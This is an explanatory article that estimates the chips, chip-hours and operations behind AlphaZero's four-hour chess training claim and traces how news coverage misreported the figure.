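# The computing behind AlphaZero's claim to have learned chess in hours

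## What did DeepMind claim about AlphaZero's chess training?

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind, an artificial-intelligence company that Google bought in 2014, introduced it on 5 December 2017 in a paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). The paper reported that AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no human games, and that after four hours of playing against itself it was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best chess programs in the world.

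Stockfish is a free chess engine, a program that analyses and plays chess, and volunteers have been improving it since 2008. It won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, a contest between engines. By then, engines had long been stronger than even the best human players. After training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28 and drawing 72. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the peer-reviewed account in the journal *Science* a year later. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* included a match of 1,000 games, of which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

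The four hours that made the headlines are wall-clock time, the time from the start of a run to its end. Wall-clock time doesn't depend on how many machines are counted, so the hours alone don't show how much computing AlphaZero used to learn chess. About 5,000 of Google's custom chips were working at once.

### How the program picks a move and how it learns

The 2017 version of Stockfish scored a position by adding up features that human experts had chosen, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each with a carefully tuned weight. It combined this score with alpha-beta search, which abandons a line of play once it is provably worse than another. This let it search tens of millions of positions a second. AlphaZero uses neither the hand-made score nor alpha-beta search.

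AlphaZero instead uses a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The network receives a position as a stack of 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares, which encode the pieces, the seven preceding positions and details such as castling rights. It returns a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves (illegal ones get zero) and a single number for the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero* describes one convolutional layer, which combines each square with its neighbours, followed by 19 blocks of two more such layers, with 256 filters in each layer. Small output sections follow these blocks. The network's size doesn't change, so every position takes the same amount of arithmetic to evaluate.

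The network's first guess at a good move can be wrong, so the program checks it with a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of positions that could follow from the current one. Each step of the search, called a simulation, starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree. It favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have scored well so far and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The network evaluates the position at the end of the path, and that value goes into the averages for the moves that led there. Each simulation therefore runs the network once, unless it ends at a position where the game is already over, which the program scores from the rules.

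During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move. It then chose a move at random, with each move's probability proportional to how often the search had visited it. In matches, it played the most visited move.

The training games came from self-play, with the program moving for both sides. When a game ended, the rules supplied the result *z*: −1, 0 or +1. A separate part of the system, the learner, used positions from these games to adjust the weights. It made the following quantity as small as it could:

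*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The squared term falls as the network's predicted result *v* gets closer to the real result. The middle term falls as the network's move probabilities **p** get closer to **π**, the distribution of the search's visits across moves. The last term discourages large weights θ, and the constant *c* sets how strongly.

The loop improves play because 800 simulations usually find better moves than the network's unaided guess. Training the network to imitate the search improves its guesses, which makes the next search stronger. In AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind published in October 2017, a new network generated games only after beating the current best one by a set margin. AlphaZero skips this test and uses the latest weights to generate the next games while training continues.

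### The published figures

A TPU, or Tensor Processing Unit, is a chip that Google designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. For the first generation, Silver and colleagues cite *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, by the Google engineers Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017). Those chips can run a trained network but cannot train one. In The Next Platform's *First In-Depth Look at Google’s New Second-Generation TPU*, Google described the earlier project as "just running inference on a single chip" (inference means running a trained network). The second generation can do both. DeepMind therefore used first-generation TPUs to play the games and a much smaller number of second-generation TPUs to train the network.

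| Chess | Silver and colleagues, 2017 preprint | Silver and colleagues, 2018 *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for self-play | 5,000 first-generation TPUs | 5,000 first-generation TPUs |
| Chips for the learner | 64 second-generation TPUs | 16 second-generation TPUs |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Positions per step | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Full training time | 9 hours | about 9 hours |
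| Point at which it passed Stockfish | 4 hours (300,000 steps) | 4 hours (300,000 steps) |
| Self-play games | 44 million | not in the main text |
| Simulations per move in training | 800 | not in the main text |
| Thinking time per move in training | 40 milliseconds | not in the main text |
| Positions searched per second in matches | 80,000 | 60,000 |

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. If all 5,000 self-play chips ran for the full nine hours, self-play took 45,000 chip-hours, including 20,000 in the first four hours.

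A training step is one update of the weights from a batch of 4,096 positions, though the press sometimes mistook steps for games. Over 700,000 steps, the learner processed about 2.87 billion positions, some of them possibly more than once. That is roughly 65 positions for each of the 44 million games. The self-play chips finished about 63 games per step.

Running 800 simulations in 40 milliseconds means 20,000 a second. This equals AlphaZero's speed per chip in the 2017 match, when it searched 80,000 positions a second on four TPUs, and is consistent with each TPU handling one game at a time. If the 2018 figure of 60,000 positions a second is right, the fit is worse, because each chip searched 15,000 a second and would need about 53 milliseconds for 800 simulations. Silver and colleagues do not explain the drop from 80,000 to 60,000, so an estimate of training speed based on match speed could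 be off by about a quarter.

The learner's hardware is less clear. DeepMind reported 64 TPUs in the 2017 paper and 16 in the 2018 paper, with the same number of steps and the same nine hours. But "TPU" had no fixed meaning in 2017. When Google announced the second generation that year, it used the word for a device with a peak speed of 180 trillion operations a second, and it grouped 64 of these devices into a "pod". Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2017* (2017) describes the same device as a board carrying four chips. Sixty-four chips fill 16 boards, so DeepMind may have used the same hardware both times and counted chips in 2017 and boards in 2018.

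This explanation is neat but unconfirmed. As Google uses the term, the preprint's 64 TPUs would be a whole pod, or 256 chips. DeepMind could also have retrained on a smaller learner. The reported training time for Go rose from 34 hours to 13 days between the papers, so they do not describe one unchanged set of runs. The uncertainty is fairly small relative to the chess total. Over nine hours, 16 chips make 144 chip-hours and 256 chips make 2,304, against 45,000 for self-play. However, a second-generation chip is not equivalent to a first-generation one, so chip-hours give only a rough idea of the learner's share.

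### Four hours and nine hours

On DeepMind's curve, AlphaZero's strength first rose above Stockfish's after four hours of training. The version that played the matches had trained for nine hours.

DeepMind drew the curve by playing successive versions of AlphaZero against one another and against Stockfish, with one second of thinking time per move, and converting the results into Elo ratings. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the score between them, with a draw counting as half a point. Under the usual formula, a player rated *d* points higher has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, which is 50% for equal ratings and 64% for a lead of 100 points.

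AlphaZero's rating passed Stockfish's after 300,000 of the 700,000 training steps. At a steady pace, those steps would have taken about 3.9 hours of the nine-hour run. The result does not seem to have been a fluke, since Silver and colleagues report in *Science* that all their independent training runs reached similar performance.

Passing Stockfish at one second per move is a narrower achievement than winning a match at tournament speed. The matches in both papers used the fully trained version, at a minute per move in 2017 and three hours per game in 2018. The four-hour version might also have done well under those conditions, since Silver and colleagues found in the preprint that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. But the version that won 28 games without a loss had trained for more than twice as long.

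AlphaZero's 28 wins and 72 draws in the earlier match gave it 64 points out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. In the later match of 1,000 games, 839 of them draws, it scored 57.45%, a lead of about 52 Elo points. AlphaZero was clearly stronger, though by less than "zero losses" suggests. Silver and colleagues caution that the many draws in high-level chess compress the Elo scale.

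The four-hour figure for chess appears in the body of both the preprint and the *Science* paper, in a sentence that also gives the times for shogi and Go. In the preprint's abstract, Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in all three games "within 24 hours". The *Science* abstract gives no duration.

### The machine that played the matches

The 5,000 chips generated self-play games for training, but a much smaller machine can run the trained network. In both matches against Stockfish, AlphaZero played on a single machine with four first-generation TPUs. According to Silver and colleagues, one of these TPUs runs a network about as fast as a Titan V, a graphics card that Nvidia sold to the public, although the designs are not directly comparable. The match machine in 2018 also had 44 ordinary processor cores, the same number as Stockfish's.

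In December 2017, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the rival engine Komodo, told Chess.com that he wanted to see how AlphaZero would play on home machines instead of Google's own computers. *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* (Klein) reports his comment alongside complaints from another grandmaster, Hikaru Nakamura. Critics objected that the fixed minute per move and the lack of an opening book had handicapped Stockfish. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports that DeepMind responded with longer games and extra matches against a version of Stockfish with a strong opening book, and that AlphaZero won all of these matches.

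On this hardware AlphaZero examined far fewer positions per second than Stockfish: 80,000 against 70 million in 2017, and 60,000 against 60 million in 2018. In 2018 it still outscored Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time. Pete reported that Stockfish began to outscore AlphaZero only when the time odds reached 30 to 1. The comparison of position counts is limited because evaluating a position with a large network takes far more arithmetic than adding up Stockfish's features. The counts also cover only play, so they don't show how much computation AlphaZero's training required.

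### How the headline travelled

The news reports appeared within a day or so of the preprint, and most of them gave the training time but not the hardware. The BBC's *Google's 'superhuman' DeepMind AI claims chess crown* reported that the algorithm outperformed Stockfish "just four hours after being given the rules of chess". It went straight on to the 100 games "that followed", so a reader would naturally conclude that a program with four hours' training had played them. The report does not mention the training hardware.

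In Chess.com's first report, Klein similarly wrote that AlphaZero needed "only four hours" to learn chess, less time than it takes to watch the *Lord of the Rings* films, and did not mention TPUs. According to *The Telegraph*'s headline, AlphaZero "learned and surpassed" all of human chess knowledge in four hours. The Week repeated that story in *Google's AI became the world's best chess player in just four hours*, but gave the number of games as "thousands" instead of 44 million. On the World Economic Forum's website, Dockrill (2017) wrote that the program took four hours "to learn the rules", although the rules were the only part of chess that DeepMind gave it at the start.

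Some writers did notice the hardware. Shimmin (2017), in *The Chess Dominance of Google’s AlphaZero Teaches Us More About Chips*, an industry analyst's blog post of 7 December, mentioned both the 5,000 and the 64 TPUs and credited them for the speed of learning. But he wrongly said that all 700,000 training steps took place in the four hours, when only 300,000 did. The business-technology site Verdict made the same mistake in a similar account and described the steps as "mini games of chess".

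In January, Crowder (2018) made a similar error about the number of games in *Artificial intelligence eats chess computers for lunch*, writing that AlphaZero played all 44 million in four hours. At a steady pace, it would have played fewer than 20 million by then. Both errors make the training look more than twice as fast as it was. They are easy to make because the DeepMind paper gives the time AlphaZero took to overtake Stockfish, but its totals cover the whole run.

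Specialists were quicker to notice what was missing. Julian Togelius of New York University, who works on game-playing AI, called AlphaZero "a clever algorithm" in NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *DeepMind’s Go playing software can now beat you at two more games*, but noted that it took 5,000 TPUs. Coverage of the *Science* paper a year later was generally fuller, and both VentureBeat and Pete gave the chip counts and the nine-hour training time.

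DeepMind disclosed the 5,000 TPUs in the preprint, in the paragraph just before the one that gives the four-hour figure. Its December 2018 blog post for the general public, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), mentioned the four hours, the nine hours and the four TPUs in the machine that played the matches, but left out the 5,000 TPUs used for training.

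## How did thousands of chips shorten the training to hours?

The chips played thousands of games at the same time. A single first-generation TPU would have needed about five years to play the 44 million games of AlphaZero's chess run. Five thousand TPUs finished in nine hours, because a game on one chip doesn't depend on the games on the others. The learner's work is harder to divide, since each weight update starts from the result of the previous one.

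### How games become weights

Researchers at Facebook rebuilt AlphaZero for Go and released their code. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes the system in detail, including parts that DeepMind covered only briefly.

Each self-play chip loads the latest weights, plays a game against itself, and sends the positions, the search's visit counts and the result to a store called the replay buffer. The buffer has a fixed size, so new games replace the oldest. The chip then starts another game, with newer weights if there are any.

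Meanwhile, the learner draws batches of 4,096 positions at random from the buffer. At each training step, it calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error on the batch, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. Periodically (every 1,000 steps in ELF OpenGo), it shares its updated weights with the self-play chips.

In this design, the self-play machines and the learner don't have to wait for each other. Tian and colleagues had first built a version that kept AlphaGo Zero's trial matches between networks. Whenever a new network won its match, every self-play machine discarded its unfinished game and started again, and the learner paused until enough new games had arrived. Removing these waits gave them more than five times as many games from the same hardware. They also trained a small network by each method for 12 hours, and the one trained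 in AlphaZero's way won all 100 games against the other. This test compared only one pair of small networks playing Go, but the margin is hard to attribute to luck. Some of AlphaZero's speed came from better organisation as well as the number of chips.

### Why games divide and updates don't

Extra chips can speed up a single game only so far, because nearly everything in it happens in order. The program can't search for its thirtieth move before it has played the twenty-ninth, and each simulation in a search relies on averages from earlier simulations. Separate games, however, can be played at the same time. Each self-play chip takes in a set of weights and sends out a record of the finished game, and it needs nothing from the other self-play chips while it plays, so 5,000 chips can produce close to 5,000 times as many games as one.

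AlphaZero's training took 700,000 steps, which had to run one after another. Several chips can share a step by splitting its batch of 4,096 positions, so 64 chips would take 64 positions each. But the chips have to combine their results before the next step can begin, and the smaller each chip's share, the larger the fraction of time spent combining. Bigger batches give the chips more to do, but beyond some size the extra positions improve each update less and less.

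In a 2018 analysis of training compute, OpenAI wrote that diminishing returns of this kind had limited the value of larger runs between 2014 and 2016. Large-scale results in those years typically used 10 to 100 GPUs (graphics chips, which also suit neural networks). OpenAI called AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero "the most visible public example of massive algorithmic parallelism". These programs could use so many chips because most of the work was producing training data, which is easy to split among them.

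### Games per hour and chip-years

Over the nine hours, the self-play chips finished an average of 4.9 million games an hour. Each chip finished about 980 games an hour, or one every 3.7 seconds. At the published 40 milliseconds a move, that allows about 92 plies per game (a ply is one move by one player). This is a believable length for a chess game, so the published figures are consistent with each other.

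The learner averaged 21.6 training steps a second, or about 88,000 positions a second. The self-play chips would have produced about 125,000 positions a second if each made 25 moves a second, so the learner drew roughly seven positions for every ten produced.

The full run took 45,000 chip-hours, or 5.1 chip-years, and AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 20,000 chip-hours, or 2.3 chip-years. In the university lecture slides *AlphaZero Results*, McAllester (2020) similarly calculates that AlphaGo Zero fit about eight years of thinking time into three days, equivalent to playing roughly a thousand games at once.

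If self-play divided perfectly, the same work would take the following times on smaller numbers of chips.

| Self-play chips | Time to overtake Stockfish | Time for the full run |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| 500 | 40 hours | 3.8 days |
| 50 | 17 days | 38 days |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 5.1 years |

These ideal times leave out the learner's own chips and apply only if the learner slows down to match the rate of new games, keeping about 63 new games per training step.

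Facebook's run offers a rough check on this kind of arithmetic. Tian and colleagues used 2,000 GPUs for self-play, each making about one move a second, and produced around 20 million games of Go in 16 days. According to the preprint, AlphaZero produced 21 million games of Go in 34 hours, at 200 milliseconds a move. At that speed, its 5,000 chips would have made 25,000 moves a second, 12.5 times Facebook's rate, and it finished in about one-eleventh of the time. The systems differed in other ways (ELF OpenGo ran twice as many simulations per move, for example), but AlphaZero's time was close to what you would expect from the move rates alone.

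### What stops the time from shrinking for ever

The method needs many rounds of playing and learning, and each round has to build on the previous ones. With 44 million chips, every game of the chess run could be played at once, and self-play would be over in seconds. But the games would be nearly useless for training, because they would all come from the untrained network, which moves almost at random.

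The learner's speed therefore sets the minimum time for the training run. At 21.6 steps a second, 700,000 steps take nine hours however many chips are playing. Extra self-play chips would only provide more games for each step, which might let the program reach a given strength in fewer steps.

Speeding up the learner alone leaves fewer new games for each update. The network then trains on the same positions repeatedly and starts to memorise them instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones, a failure known as overfitting. ELF OpenGo produced about 13 games per training step, and Tian and colleagues found that going well below 10 harmed training. They therefore kept to a single training machine with eight GPUs, even though they could have added more.

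AlphaGo Zero worked with 7 games per step, so ten is not a general rule. Its batches held 2,048 positions, the same as ELF OpenGo's. In the Go preprint, AlphaZero had 30 games per step, compared with ELF OpenGo's 13, but its batches were twice as large. For every thousand positions in the batches, AlphaZero had 7.3 new games and ELF OpenGo had 6.3.

A self-play chip uses the weights it last loaded while the learner keeps updating the network, so its weights are always slightly stale. The lag was probably small in AlphaZero's chess run. The learner made about 80 training steps during one game, and if it published weights every 1,000 steps, as ELF OpenGo did, a new version was available every 46 seconds.

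ELF OpenGo had a much longer lag. Each GPU played many games at once, so a single game took around an hour, while new weights appeared every 10 to 15 minutes. A game could start under one version of the network and finish under a later one. Tian and colleagues tested whether this mixing did harm and found the effect mild, partly because the replay buffer already held games from more than 25 versions. However, according to the documentation for OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games for AI research, running too many self-play processes for the available hardware slows each game and makes its data more out of date.

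These limits also interact. To finish the chess run in about five minutes, DeepMind would have needed a learner 100 times as fast, and 500,000 self-play chips to generate the same number of games per update. Each chip would then have had time to play only about 88 games in a row, and the learner would have made about 8,000 updates during each game. Nobody has shown that AlphaZero would still learn well under those conditions.

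### The same steps, very different hours

DeepMind's Go results show how little a count of training steps or hours can reveal. DeepMind reported three Go runs of 700,000 training steps each. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the first, AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. The other two are the AlphaZero runs in the preprint and in *Science*. All three overtook AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

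| Go | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | AlphaZero, 2017 preprint | AlphaZero, 2018 *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Positions per step | 2,048 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 21 million | 140 million |
| Games per step | 7 | 30 | 200 |
| Training time | 3 days | 34 hours | 13 days |
| Self-play chip-hours | unknown | 170,000 | 1.56 million |
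| Overtook AlphaGo Lee after | 36 hours | 8 hours (165,000 steps) | 30 hours (74,000 steps) |

Yamashita's message to a computer Go mailing list, *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, quotes the figure of 140 million games from the supplement to the *Science* paper. The chip-hours are the training time multiplied by the 5,000 self-play chips that DeepMind reported both times, assuming all of them ran throughout.

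The later AlphaZero run, reported in *Science*, overtook AlphaGo Lee at Go after 74,000 training steps, less than half the 165,000 steps needed by the earlier run in the preprint. However, it took almost four times as long to get there. Both runs used the same number of chips, so the chip-hours rose in proportion, from about 40,000 to 150,000. If each run played games at a steady pace, the earlier one had played about 5 million by that point and the later one about 14 million. The extra games per step seem to have made each step more effective, but the later run needed more games in total to reach the same mark.

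Training steps are a poor unit for comparing runs. Each step is one update to the neural network, and the number of games played per update ranged from 7 to 200. Games aren't a consistent unit either, since AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move and AlphaZero ran 800.

Training hours are a poor measure of efficiency when the number of chips is unknown. AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaZero took 8 in the preprint, but Tian and colleagues point out that DeepMind didn't say how many machines generated AlphaGo Zero's games, so the total computation is hard to compare. They also mistakenly say that AlphaZero needed 8 hours to match the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. In the preprint, the 8 hours refer to the older and weaker AlphaGo Lee.

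The extra computing in the 2018 run doesn't appear to have made AlphaZero much stronger. In the preprint, AlphaZero won 60 of its 100 games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero. In *Science*, it won 61% of its games against the same program after nine times as many self-play chip-hours. However, the time limits differed, and a 100-game match has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so these results don't rule out a modest improvement.

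### Did DeepMind explain the change?

In March 2019, Yamashita compared the two versions of the table, noted that the chess and shogi figures had stayed the same, and asked whether the new Go figures were a typo. A typo is unlikely because the 13 days also appear in the main text of the *Science* paper, and the point at which AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee changed as well.

In the main text, Silver and colleagues give no reason for the longer Go run. DeepMind's blog post of December 2018 says that the amount of training depends on the "style and complexity" of the game, and it gives 13 days for Go without mentioning the earlier 34 hours. Complexity might explain why Go took longer than chess, but it can't explain why one Go run took about nine times as long as the other.

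The drop in the learner's reported number of TPUs, from 64 to 16, can't fully explain the longer training time. Even if the learner really had a quarter of the chips and ran four times slower, 34 hours would have grown to less than six days. The chess run stayed at nine hours despite the same reported cut.

Silver and colleagues announced one change to the method. In the preprint, they used the same schedule of learning rates for all three games (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights), but for *Science* they varied the schedule by game. They didn't connect this to the longer training. Self-play continued at about three-quarters of its earlier rate, 450,000 games an hour against 620,000, while the learner ran at about a ninth of its earlier speed. These figures would also fit DeepMind deliberately slowing the learner so that more games were played for each update. This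 is a guess from the totals, and DeepMind may have had another reason.

### Quick in hours, slow in games

AlphaZero had played roughly 20 million games of chess after four hours of training. This is an estimate, because DeepMind didn't publish the count at that point. It assumes that the 44 million games in the full run were spread evenly, which gives 18.9 million games when measured by training steps and 19.6 million when measured by hours.

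Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would finish with 182,500. AlphaZero played more than a hundred times as many in its first four hours, or nearly 4,000 per chip. It learned in so little time because it could play so many games in parallel, which a person can't do.

The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaZero. Stockfish was already far stronger than any human, so AlphaZero must have passed the best human players after fewer games. People also have books, coaches and the recorded games of others to learn from, while AlphaZero had only the rules. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues instead compare the program with humanity as a whole, which built up its knowledge of Go over "millions of games played over thousands of years". Beside that total, 20 million games is less startling, though it is still an enormous amount of practice for a single player.

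Tian and colleagues found that in Go, too, a program needed far more games than people do. ELF OpenGo took orders of magnitude more of them than human professionals to reach the same level. Part of the reason was that it learned less from each example. Human beginners understand a ladder, a forced chase that can run across the board, after seeing a few. ELF OpenGo was still making mistakes with ladders late in a run of 20 million games, and Tian and colleagues suspect that it was memorising particular cases.

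## How many operations did the chess run take?

AlphaZero's nine-hour chess run took about 10²² operations, or ten thousand billion billion additions and multiplications. Nearly all of them went into playing the games, and AlphaZero had done a little under half when it overtook Stockfish. DeepMind reported the chips and hours used but not the number of operations, so this total is an estimate from its published figures. The true total is probably between 5 × 10²¹ and 1.5 × 10²².

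Researchers call one addition or multiplication a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and often use the word for whole-number arithmetic as well. They also give large totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The chess run took roughly 110 petaflop/s-days.

OpenAI and Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, each estimate training compute in two ways. One is to count the operations in a single run of the network and multiply by the number of runs. The other is to multiply the chips' peak speed by the time they ran and by their utilisation, the share of peak speed that the program achieved. Both groups prefer the first method when they have enough information, because they usually have to guess the utilisation. Both methods are possible for AlphaZero, and Google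 has published utilisation measurements for a very similar program.

### One evaluation of a position

Almost all the arithmetic happens in the network's convolutional layers. A typical one takes in a stack of 256 grids of 8 by 8 squares and produces another stack of the same size. To fill one square of one output grid, it takes that square and its eight neighbours from all 256 input grids, multiplies each of these 2,304 numbers by a weight, and adds up the products. It does this for all 64 squares of all 256 output grids:

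64 × 256 × 2,304 = 37.7 million multiply-adds

The first layer and the 19 blocks of two layers each make 39 convolutional layers. The Chessprogramming wiki lists one more in the output section that rates moves. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study of the chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, confirms the 19 two-layer blocks.

| Part of the network | Multiply-adds per position |
|---|---|
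| First layer (119 grids in, 256 out) | 17.5 million |
| 38 layers in the 19 blocks | 1,434.5 million |
| Extra layer before the move probabilities | 37.7 million |
| Move probabilities (73 grids out) | 1 to 11 million |
| Expected result | under 0.1 million |
| Total | about 1.5 billion |

The range for the move probabilities depends on whether that last layer includes neighbouring squares, but this hardly affects the total. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so one evaluation takes about 3 billion FLOP.

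Squares on the edge of the board lack some neighbours, so the program fills the gaps with zeros. About a sixth of the multiplications in a typical layer involve these zeros. The total here includes these multiplications, as the usual counting formulas do.

Epoch AI's table of formulas, which readers might use to check this calculation, has an error in its entry for convolutions. The entry multiplies by the height and width of the grid twice, when the second pair should be the height and width of the filter (3 by 3 here). For a chessboard, this makes the result about seven times too high.

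The tree search also uses arithmetic to choose which move to follow at each point. This takes perhaps thousands of operations per simulation, compared with 3 billion for the network, so it barely changes the total.

### Counting the evaluations

In training, AlphaZero spent 40 milliseconds on each move, so a chip that played without a break made 25 moves a second. Nine hours is 32,400 seconds, which gives:

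5,000 chips × 32,400 seconds × 25 moves = 4.05 × 10⁹ moves

4.05 × 10⁹ moves × 800 simulations = 3.24 × 10¹² evaluations

3.24 × 10¹² evaluations × 3.0 × 10⁹ FLOP = 9.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

The chess run took about 112 petaflop/s-days of computing. Choosing a single move during training took 2.4 trillion operations. In the 2017 match, AlphaZero had a minute per move on four TPUs and used about 6,000 times as many operations for each move.

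The number of moves is plausible for the 44 million games that DeepMind reported, since it gives the average of 92 plies per game calculated earlier, or 46 moves by each side. Silver and colleagues' preprint includes some much longer games, such as wins over Stockfish in 95, 100 and 117 moves, but these are a poor guide to the length of self-play games. They were slow games between two very strong programs, whereas the self-play games were fast and many were played by a half-trained network.

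### Counting from the hardware

A first-generation TPU has a peak speed of 92 trillion operations a second. Its central grid has 256 by 256 units, each of which multiplies two 8-bit whole numbers and adds the result to a running total. Google's conference slides, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, give the peak as the product of 65,536 units, two operations per unit and 700 million cycles a second. Like the total above, this peak counts a multiply-add as two operations, so the two figures are comparable.

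At peak speed, the self-play chips could have done the following in nine hours:

5,000 chips × 92 × 10¹² FLOP a second × 32,400 seconds = 1.5 × 10²² FLOP

Counting evaluations gives a total that is 65% of what the chips could have done at maximum speed. A single chip running 20,000 evaluations a second, at 3 billion FLOP each, performs 60 trillion FLOP a second out of a possible 92 trillion.

That utilisation would be high for most programs. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation at 30–50% for large distributed training runs, and OpenAI usually assumed 33% for GPUs. Jouppi and colleagues found that six of Google's own programs averaged only 21.4 trillion operations a second, or 23% of peak, on the first-generation TPU.

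One of the six, however, ran at 86 trillion operations a second, or 93% of the peak. Jouppi and colleagues call it CNN0, and it is almost certainly the network from AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program. They say that one of their two convolutional networks was from AlphaGo, but not which one. But CNN0 used each weight 2,888 times after loading it, and they list it as processing 8 inputs at a time. That works out to exactly 361 uses per input, which is the number of points on a Go board.

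AlphaGo's network suited the chip because its layers gave every unit in the chip's grid a useful weight. AlphaZero's should fit just as well. A typical layer connects 256 input grids to 256 output grids, so the weights for one square of the 3-by-3 filter fill the chip's 256-by-256 grid exactly. Jouppi and colleagues' other convolutional network had some narrower layers, so about half of the units held no useful weight even when the grid was active, and the network ran at only 14.1 trillion operations a second.

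The 93% leaves out the time the TPU spent exchanging data with its host, the ordinary computer that controls it. For AlphaGo, this was equal to 51% of the TPU's own running time. If none of this exchange overlapped with the TPU's work, AlphaGo's utilisation falls from 93% to 62%. Jouppi and colleagues' hardware counters also showed the grid active for 78.2% of the time, which is lower than the figure from their measurements of the running program. They acknowledge that the two don't quite agree.

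| Assumed utilisation | Share of peak | Self-play total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, as measured in the running program | 93% | 1.4 × 10²² |
| AlphaGo, by hardware counters | 78% | 1.2 × 10²² |
| AlphaZero, from counting evaluations | 65% | 9.7 × 10²¹ |
| AlphaGo in the running program, plus time with the host | 62% | 9.2 × 10²¹ |
| AlphaGo by hardware counters, plus time with the host | 52% | 7.7 × 10²¹ |
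| OpenAI's usual assumption for GPUs | 33% | 4.9 × 10²¹ |
| Average of Google's six programs | 23% | 3.5 × 10²¹ |

AlphaZero's 65% of peak is within the range measured for AlphaGo, so the two ways of counting operations agree well. An estimate based only on the chips and hours, assuming the usual third of peak, would have given half as many operations.

The agreement between the two calculations tests the speed of each chip. It can't confirm the number of chips or the nine hours, because both calculations multiply by the same 45,000 chip-hours.

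### Was that speed possible for chess?

Chess is harder than Go to run efficiently on a first-generation TPU because the board is smaller. The chip fetches the network's weights from a separate memory, and it can do about 1,350 multiply-adds in the time it takes to fetch one weight. If it uses each weight for fewer multiply-adds than that, it has to wait for the next one. Processing eight Go positions together uses each weight for 2,888 multiply-adds, which is enough to avoid waiting, but eight chess positions use it for only 8 × 64 = 512, which would limit the chip to 38% of its peak speed.

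To evaluate 20,000 chess positions a second, each TPU must therefore have processed at least 14 at a time. DeepMind could have run many simulations of the same search together, or had each chip switch between several games. Silver and colleagues don't say which they did. The number of operations would be the same either way, but running simulations together changes the search slightly, since they can't use one another's results.

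The chip's speed also implies that AlphaZero used 8-bit arithmetic throughout self-play. Jouppi and colleagues report that the grid runs at half speed when either the weights or the data have 16 bits, and at a quarter when both do. Half speed is 46 trillion operations a second, less than the 60 trillion AlphaZero needed.

DeepMind's figures for Go and shogi allow the same calculation. AlphaZero used the same network design for all three games, but the larger boards need more arithmetic.

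| Game, 2017 preprint | FLOP per evaluation | Evaluations per chip per second | FLOP per chip per second | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 3.0 billion | 20,000 | 60 trillion | 65% |
| Go | 16.2 billion | 4,000 | 65 trillion | 70% |
| Shogi | 3.9 billion | 10,000 | 39 trillion | 42% |

The Go and chess figures are close even though a Go evaluation takes more than five times as much arithmetic, as you'd expect if the network's arithmetic limited the speed in both games. The shogi figure differs from both. The host computer may have slowed shogi down, since players can return captured pieces to the board, which gives the program more possible moves to process, but DeepMind gives no explanation.

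The chips' peak speed also limits the average length of the self-play games. If every simulation needed a full evaluation, 44 million games averaging more than 141 plies would have required more than 1.5 × 10²² operations, which is more than the chips could have done in nine hours.

### The learner's share

The learner did far less arithmetic than the self-play chips. For each position in a batch, it runs the network forwards to get a prediction, then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so both OpenAI and Epoch AI multiply the forward pass by three:

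700,000 steps × 4,096 positions × 3 × 3.0 × 10⁹ FLOP = 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is 0.3 petaflop/s-days, about the same as OpenAI's estimate for DeepSpeech2, a speech-recognition system. Self-play took about 380 times as much.

Most of this gap comes from the search. Producing one position for the learner took 800 evaluations, or 2.4 trillion FLOP, which is 267 times the 9 billion FLOP needed to learn from it once. The rest comes from self-play generating more positions (about 4.05 billion) than the learner sampled (2.87 billion).

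The usual formula for training compute can therefore badly underestimate AlphaZero's total. OpenAI's version multiplies the operations in a forward pass by three and by the number of training examples, which works for a network trained on existing data, such as photographs. For AlphaZero, it would give only the learner's 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations and leave out those used to make the data. A database entry that counted only the learner could be hundreds of times too low.

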